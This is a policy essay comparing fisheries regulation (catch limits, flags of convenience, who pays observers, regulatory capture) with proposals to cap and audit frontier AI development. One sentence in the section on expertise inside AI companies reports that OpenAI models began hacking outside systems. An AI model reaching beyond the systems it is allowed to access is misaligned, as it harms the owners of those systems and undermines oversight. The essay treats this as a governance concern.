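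The recovery was also partly due to luck. An unusually large number of tuna hatched in 2003, before any of the reforms, and the higher minimum size later protected many of them. Fish that hatched after the deep cuts were too young to account for the first signs of growth, so the cuts probably helped more by letting the 2003 fish survive to spawn repeatedly.

Better enforcement did not end the illegal trade. In October 2018 Europol announced that Spanish police and their partners had arrested 79 people and seized more than 80 tonnes of bluefin. It estimated that the network sold 2,500 tonnes a year, some of it under documents for legal fish. That was about 9% of the 2018 limit, whereas the 2007 catch exceeded that year's limit by more than 100%. Other networks may have gone undetected, but the stock kept growing.

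In this case, the pressure on ICCAT's members came from a separate body with power over the market. It threatened a loss far larger than any fine, and the members could avoid that loss by changing their own rules. A similar threat could work on AI developers that depend on foreign customers. It would be weaker against a developer that used its strongest model only for its own research, because the developer could benefit from the model without selling it, while tuna earn nothing until they are sold.

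### Boats that change flags

Even a well-enforced agreement binds only the countries that join it. On the high seas, the country whose flag a fishing boat flies normally has jurisdiction over it. An owner can register the boat in a country that has not joined the agreement or makes little effort to enforce it, which is called using a flag of convenience. The boat may keep the same crew, owner and fishing grounds.

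In the 1990s, boats flying the flags of Belize, Honduras and Panama caught Atlantic bluefin outside ICCAT's rules. ICCAT could not give orders to those governments, so in 1996 it told its members to stop importing bluefin from those countries. Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and the members then lifted the ban on its fish. The measure worked partly because Japan, the main buyer, was a member.

Curbing illegal fishing for Patagonian toothfish, sold in restaurants as Chilean sea bass, took a wider set of measures. The commission for Antarctic waters estimated that illegal boats took more than 30,000 tonnes in the 1996–97 season, about three times the legal catch. From 2000 its members required a document to accompany each consignment from the boat to the final importer, and barred listed vessels from landing fish in their ports. By the end of the decade the estimated illegal catch was below 2,000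 tonnes a year. Naval patrols also seized boats during this period, so the documents alone don't explain the decline. The later estimates are also less reliable, because some illegal crews switched to nets whose catches were hard to estimate.

Pursuing boats at sea was expensive and did not always lead to a conviction. In 2003 an Australian patrol ship chased the *Viarsa 1* for three weeks across about 3,900 nautical miles, and a jury later acquitted the accused crew. The boat flew the flag of Uruguay, a member of the Antarctic commission, so membership alone did not guarantee that a country would control its boats.

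Refusing a boat entry to port is a cheaper way to enforce the rules, because the boat has to unload and refuel somewhere. A treaty that took effect in 2016 requires its members to turn away foreign boats, or deny them services, when there is good evidence of illegal fishing. More than 80 parties have joined, including China in 2025. Illegal boats may still be able to land in countries that haven't joined, but as more join, the remaining ports tend to be farther away and take more fuel to reach.

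### Countries outside an AI agreement

A developer could do something similar by renting a data centre in a country without a cap. Its researchers could stay where they are and send the work abroad. The measures used in fisheries have rough counterparts for AI.

| Fisheries measure | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holding owners responsible under any flag | Applying the cap to a company's compute worldwide | Needs records from foreign data centres |
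| Refusing entry to port | Refusing chips, repairs and cloud services | Installed chips keep working |
| Catch document | Record of each chip's owners and location | Misses chips sold before the record began |
| Import ban | Barring the developer's models from the market | Doesn't reach models used only internally |

Responsibility for compute should therefore follow the company and its owners, wherever the data centre is. Chip controls can then deal with companies that have no presence in any member country. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, along with sanctions and visa bans. These controls would work more slowly than refusing to refuel a boat, because a data centre can run for years on chips it already has. But its owner would fall behind as others bought newer chips.

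Scher and colleagues also propose incentives, such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Small countries that hope to attract data centres might accept these, since most are unlikely to build frontier models themselves.

China differs from other outsiders because it has its own leading AI developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up.

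A leader that slows down alone, whether gradually or by pausing completely, can delay the frontier by no more than the length of its lead if its rivals' pace stays the same. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese developers catch up after 12 months, by which time the Americans have made six months' progress. The slowdown has therefore delayed the frontier by six months, the same as a complete pause would have.

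That condition may be wrong. In *America First*, mtslive argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether the country could pace AI without China. If followers learn much of what they know from the leader's models and publications, they will also slow when the leader does. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the American lead in tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less computing power. Both could be true for a while, so an American cap could begin without China, with regular checks on how quickly Chinese models were catching up.

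American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to impose them would be a poor way to enforce a future agreement. A penalty that applies whether or not a country complies gives it no reason to comply. To regain leverage, the United States would have to relax some controls when China accepted verified limits and restore them after a breach. ICCAT similarly opened its members' markets to Panama once Panama had joined. Many American officials would object that extra chips would strengthen a rival, and the chips would remain in China if the agreement failed. Delivering them in small batches to monitored data centres would reduce that risk.

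Daley thinks the two governments might accept limited monitoring if both expect to keep competing and neither believes a small lead would last. A country that expected lasting dominance would have little reason to reveal how far ahead it was. He therefore considers a more modest agreement without caps, in which each side declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. If one side broke the agreement, the other could respond first by increasing inspections and then by suspending access to its market.

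Before the US and Chinese governments' meeting in September 2026, the Center for American Progress argued that both need time for control of AI to catch up with its capabilities, and that they could start creating that time together. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's regulators already require registration and testing of models and have not dramatically slowed innovation. Domestic registration is much less intrusive than admitting American inspectors, but it would give Chinese officials a starting point for a system of declarations.

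Until a wider agreement exists, the members of a smaller one need a rule for responding to outsiders. In the mackerel dispute, the European Union first followed the scientific advice and then raised its quota to match its rivals. An AI agreement could instead set in advance how far each member's cap may rise if tests show that an outsider's models are within, say, three months of the frontier. This would give outsiders some influence over the cap, and a member that disliked the limits might exaggerate the outsiders' progress. Evaluators from several countries should therefore run the tests, and any increase should expire after a few months unless new tests support it.

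## Regulatory capture and who pays the monitors

Any cap depends on a regulator that will apply it when powerful companies object. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulator that should be controlling it. The fishing industry has influenced the size of catch limits, the councils that write the rules, and the terms on which monitors work. Most of this influence is legal, and some of it is useful, because fishers know things that officials don't.

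### Catch limits above the scientific advice

EU fisheries ministers settle many of the year's catch limits in about three days of closed negotiations. Each country has a fixed share of each EU limit, so a minister who wants more fish for their own fleet has to raise the total or swap quota with another country. If a country's share is 20%, its minister must raise the total by 5,000 tonnes to get its fleet another 1,000. The other countries' fleets get the remaining 4,000, so their ministers have little reason to object.

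O'Leary (2012) compared the catch limits ministers set for 11 stocks between 1987 and 2011 with the scientific advice. Ministers exceeded the advice in 68% of cases, and their limits averaged 33% to 37% above it. In her simulations, setting limits this way made a stock far more likely to collapse. *Politics is driving fish stocks to collapse* (2011) gives the most extreme example, a 1993 hake limit for the waters around Spain and Portugal that was 12 times what scientists had proposed. Iceland's politicians followed scientific advice much more closely.

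*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) examined about 1,500 EU decisions on catch limits from 2001 to 2015. On average, ministers allowed 20% more than the scientific advice, or about 471,000 extra tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but ministers still exceeded the advice for about seven limits in ten, as often as before. Countries facing the deepest recommended cuts tended to win the largest increases above the advice. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

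*Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* extends the record to 2019 and finds a similar decline, from 39% to 10%. Britain has continued to set limits above scientific advice since leaving the EU. According to Blue Marine Foundation (2026), a campaign group that cites the government's scientists, 66% of British limits exceeded the advice in 2020, 54% in 2025 and 58% in 2026.

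The fishing industry disputes that this does much harm. The NFFO, a British fishermen's federation, asks in *Scientific advice and ministers’ responsibility to manage fisheries* how stocks could be doing so well if ministers routinely set unsustainable limits. Many stocks have improved. Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025) report in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* that the share of EU stocks in the North Atlantic that fleets were overfishing fell from just under 75% in 2004 to almost 20% in 2023.

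GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) reports that about 70% of commercial stocks in northern EU waters are overfished, too small or collapsed. This is compatible with the 20% figure, which counts only stocks that fleets are now fishing too hard, while the 70% includes stocks that remain small. GEOMAR also notes that catches often stayed below inflated limits because fishers stopped when the last fish cost more to catch than they were worth. AI developers would be less likely to leave an allowance unused while more compute still produced better models.

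GEOMAR's researchers describe an "overfishing ratchet", in which each stage of setting a catch limit pushes it higher. If scientists overestimate the safe catch by 10%, the European Commission proposes 10% more than they advise, and ministers add another 10%, then the limit ends up 33% too high, although nobody made a large change. The researchers want an institution as independent as a central bank to set a maximum catch for each stock, which politicians could not exceed.

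Zimmermann and colleagues call this undemocratic. They argue that science cannot determine whether the Baltic should have more cod or more sprat, or whether a slower recovery is acceptable if it keeps more fishing businesses alive. They also point out that from 2020 to 2023 ministers set limits for western Baltic cod below the scientific advice. The three work at German federal fisheries institutes, which belong to the advisory system being criticized, but their point about values is valid regardless.

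One compromise would be to copy how Britain sets interest rates. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides what interest rate will meet it. For AI, elected politicians could choose the acceptable chance that a cap turns out to be too high, and an independent body could calculate the cap. Politicians could still loosen the cap by accepting more risk. Under the buffer formula used for Pacific fish, with σ of 1, raising the accepted chance from 1% to 10% makes the limit 2.8 times as large. But they would have to announce that they were accepting ten times the risk, which is harder to defend than a deal reached in late-night talks.

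How a regulator divides the cap also affects lobbying. Fixed shares weaken the race between operators, but they give all operators a common interest in a larger total. If each AI developer held a fixed percentage of the cap, even companies that disagreed on other issues could lobby together to raise it.

### Industry seats on American fishery councils

The United States lets the fishing industry help write the rules. Eight regional councils draft fishery plans, which the federal fisheries agency approves and turns into regulations (US Supreme Court, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 2024). Their members include state officials, a representative of the agency, and people with a stake in the fishery. State governors nominate most of the stakeholders, and the US commerce secretary appoints them.

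Two 2003 studies, one by Thomas Okey and the other by Josh Eagle, Sarah Newkirk and Barton Thompson, found that commercial and recreational fishing interests held a large majority of the appointed seats. Members could vote on matters such as catch limits in fisheries they earned money from, as long as they disclosed the interest and it was not too large a part of the fishery.

Defenders of the councils reply that fishers know where the fish are, which gear works in which waters, and how crews will respond to a new rule. Fishers may also be more willing to obey rules they helped to write. British Columbia's camera audit, which fishers helped to design, lends this some support. But New England has a council too, and many fishers there still considered the rules arbitrary, so industry seats do not guarantee acceptance.

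Eagle and his colleagues proposed separating the decision on how many fish the fleet may take from the decision on who may take them. Congress did part of this in 2006. Councils still divide the catch and choose the rules on gear and seasons, but the yearly limits they set must prevent overfishing and cannot exceed the level their scientific committees recommend.

Overfishing has declined since then. The federal list of stocks being fished too hard had about 40 entries in 2010, just before the new limits took full effect, fewer than 30 in 2013, and 15 in the latest count. The reform was meant to reduce overfishing, but many fisheries also adopted catch shares or stricter gear rules during those years. Overfishing also fell sharply in Europe, where ministers kept the power to exceed the advice. The American ceiling probably helped, especially in regions where councils had resisted cuts, but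 no comparison shows how much.

The industry also kept some indirect influence over the limit. Each council appoints the members of its scientific committee and decides how much risk of overshooting to accept, so a council that wants a larger catch can look for more optimistic scientists or accept a higher risk. The law restricts the council's choice of members to government employees, academics and independent experts.

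### Expertise inside AI companies

An AI regulator would have a stronger reason than a fisheries regulator to give seats to the industry, because most of the people who understand how to train frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies also own the training records, the unreleased models and most of the necessary chips. Fisheries agencies have research ships, so they can test a skipper's claim that a bay is full of cod. The closest equivalent for AI is a public laboratory with its own compute and staff, and the right to test internal models. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it depends on companies for access to unreleased ones.

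Recruiting the staff would be expensive. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, while rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. He expects outside evaluators who work beside company employees for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for jobs there. A ban on moving straight from the regulator to a developer would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but would also deter some good candidates. Higher public salaries would help with both problems.

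A company that has the knowledge may not act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A regulator should therefore be able to hear from the engineers who gave such warnings as well as from executives.

The division of roles in American fisheries law would suit a cap on AI development. Developers could advise on how to count compute, which tests are misleading and how long a safety upgrade takes. They could even propose how to divide the cap. But they should have no vote on its size or on who sits on the scientific committee. The regulator should publish their advice so that rivals and outside researchers can challenge it.

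### The herring boats that sued over observers

The industry can also gain influence over the monitors by paying them, or avoid monitoring by refusing to pay. Both issues arose in the Atlantic herring fishery, where a dispute over who should pay the observers led to one of the most important recent rulings on the power of American agencies.

In 2020 the federal fisheries agency approved a plan for monitors to cover half of all trips by certain herring boats. The agency would decide for each trip whether the boat needed a monitor. If it required one but did not send one at public expense, the owner had to hire a government-certified contractor. The agency estimated that the contractor could cost $710 a day and reduce the owner's yearly returns by up to 20%.

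Several family businesses sued. The fisheries law expressly requires three groups to pay for observers: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programmes, and boats under the North Pacific council. It caps the fees for the last two groups at 2% or 3% of the catch's value. It does not specify whether Atlantic herring boats must pay. The owners argued that Congress would not have capped fees for large, profitable North Pacific operators while silently allowing much higher charges for small herring boats. The government argued that the power to require observers included the power to make boats pay for them, just as companies usually pay to comply with regulations.

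Two appeals courts sided with the government, relying at least partly on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent. *Chevron* required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if they would have read the law differently. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, but it did not decide whether herring boats had to pay.

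The lower courts therefore had to reconsider that question. Mills (2025), in *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld*, reports that a federal judge in Rhode Island interpreted the law himself and still ruled for the agency. He found that Congress had given it discretion to adopt "necessary and appropriate" measures, and that these could include making the industry pay for monitors. The boat owners appealed (New Civil Liberties Alliance, *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Illegal Fishery Monitoring Rule*, 2025).

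By then the programme had stopped. In a letter of 1 May 2026, filed with the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Herring Area 1A 2026 Effort Controls* (2026), the head of the agency acknowledged that monitoring had never reached half of all trips. The government had fully reimbursed the boats for the two years in which the programme partly operated, and in November 2022 it had announced the programme's suspension for lack of resources. The agency head asked the New England council, which had just declined to revisit the programme, to consider withdrawing it. If the council did not act, the commerce secretary could start the withdrawal himself. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), written by the boat owners' lead lawyer, points out that the letter gives cost and inefficiency as reasons and does not mention the Supreme Court's ruling.

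Six years of dispute over who should pay left too little monitoring to evaluate. An AI law should state plainly who pays for evaluators, how much, and who may change the amount. After *Loper Bright*, American courts will not defer to an agency's reading of a vague law, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake could afford years of litigation.

### Fees, levies and public money

| Funding | In a fishery | For AI | Main weakness |
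|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The boat hires and pays an approved observer | The developer hires and pays its auditor | The monitor may need the operator's goodwill |
| Levy | Boats pay a public body, which hires observers | Developers pay a regulator, which assigns evaluators | Income varies with whatever the levy is charged on |
| Public money | Taxpayers fund the observers | Taxpayers fund the evaluators | A government can cut the budget |

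A direct daily fee is hardest on small boats. At $710 a day, an observer costs 36% of a $2,000 daily catch but less than 4% of a $20,000 one. A 2% levy would charge the two boats $40 and $400. The levy also lets officials choose the observer, so a boat's owner can't stop hiring one who writes an unwelcome report.

But a levy on the value of the catch may raise less when fish are scarce, which is when monitoring matters most. If a three-day trip brings in $20,000, a 3% levy raises $600, while an observer costs $2,130. The levy can pay for observers on about 28% of trips. If the catch per trip falls by half, it can pay for observers on only 14%.

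When the public pays for monitoring, the fleet is not charged, but politicians can cut the funding. The New England Fishery Management Council (2025) reported that the federal fisheries agency had lost 545 posts and that several planned stock assessments had become "data updates". Under the Pacific council's rules, such an update would not stop the uncertainty buffer from growing. Cutting the science budget could therefore lower the fleet's catch limit, which gives the industry some reason to defend that budget.

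The AI industry could easily afford a levy. Anthropic's revenue in August was running at $65 billion a year, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026). A levy of 0.1% would raise $65 million a year, enough to pay 100 evaluators $400,000 each and leave $25 million for equipment and compute. Basing the levy on compute instead of revenue would make the regulator's income grow with the activity it has to monitor, and would also reach a developer that earned little because it kept its best models for internal use.

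Levies can still make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees if those companies can choose which regulator to pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could switch between federal supervisors by changing their type of licence, and each supervisor was funded by fees from the banks it oversaw. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which critics considered more lenient and which Congress later abolished. An AI developer should not be able to choose its regulator or escape the levy by moving its headquarters to another state.

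### The White House accord

The auditing arrangement that American AI companies have accepted so far is closest to the direct fee. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

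The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they pose risks such as cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

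The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not rule out later legislation, but it creates no legal duties and does not limit compute, capability or speed. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu.

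The original text had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

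Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree with the auditor to leave the largest risks out of scope. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

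Even the herring rule was stricter than the accord in two respects. The government certified the observers and decided which trips needed one, whereas the accord lets the developer choose both the auditor and what the auditor examines.

An auditor whom the developer can dismiss has money at stake in every finding. If the contract is worth $10 million a year and would otherwise last five more years, a harsh report that raises the chance of immediate dismissal by 40 percentage points costs the auditor $20 million on average. If a regulator assigned the auditor for a fixed term and paid it from a levy, that cost would disappear.

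Good experimental evidence shows that such arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors, but an AI regulator could adopt all the changes together.

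Karpf doubts that voluntary monitoring can work without government enforcement. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The accord could still be useful practice, because by early 2027 six companies should have named auditors and board committees, which a later law could make answerable to a regulator.

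### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Fishing operators usually seek looser limits, while some critics accuse leading AI companies of seeking stricter ones to hold back their competitors. Sacks says that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win regulations that only Anthropic can easily comply with, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and openly available models. He also warns that a new agency would create long approval queues for models and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

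Fixed costs do favour large companies. Safety checks that cost $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Such exemptions largely resolve the complaint about start-ups if the thresholds are high enough and growing companies have time to prepare before they cross them.

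Karpf's criticism is harder to answer with exemptions. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rule would cost rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

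Pacing can also help a leader by slowing everyone down. Suppose company B is six months behind company A. If a cap halves the speed of both, B needs 12 months to reach the point where A is today, so A can sell the better model for twice as long before B matches it. An absolute ceiling has the opposite effect, because once A reaches it and has to stop, B catches up in six months.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it admitted outside evaluators and delayed its next model before any rival had to do the same. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could erase nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Karpf wrote in September, before the delay, that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

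A costly gesture is evidence of sincerity only if the company does not expect to profit from it. If the delay costs $2 billion and a cap that preserved Anthropic's lead would be worth $20 billion, even a purely selfish company would accept the delay if it raised the chance of such a cap by more than 10 percentage points. Outsiders cannot measure these amounts, so they cannot infer the company's motive from the delay.

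Legislators do not have to settle whether developers that support pacing are acting out of self-interest. The four companies in the Pacific whiting fishery stood to profit from the cooperative they proposed, and it still ended their race for fish. The important questions are whether the rule reduces the danger and how it treats competitors. Legislators could ask Anthropic, and every other developer that supports pacing, whether it would accept the same absolute ceiling for each company, even if that meant losing the lead.
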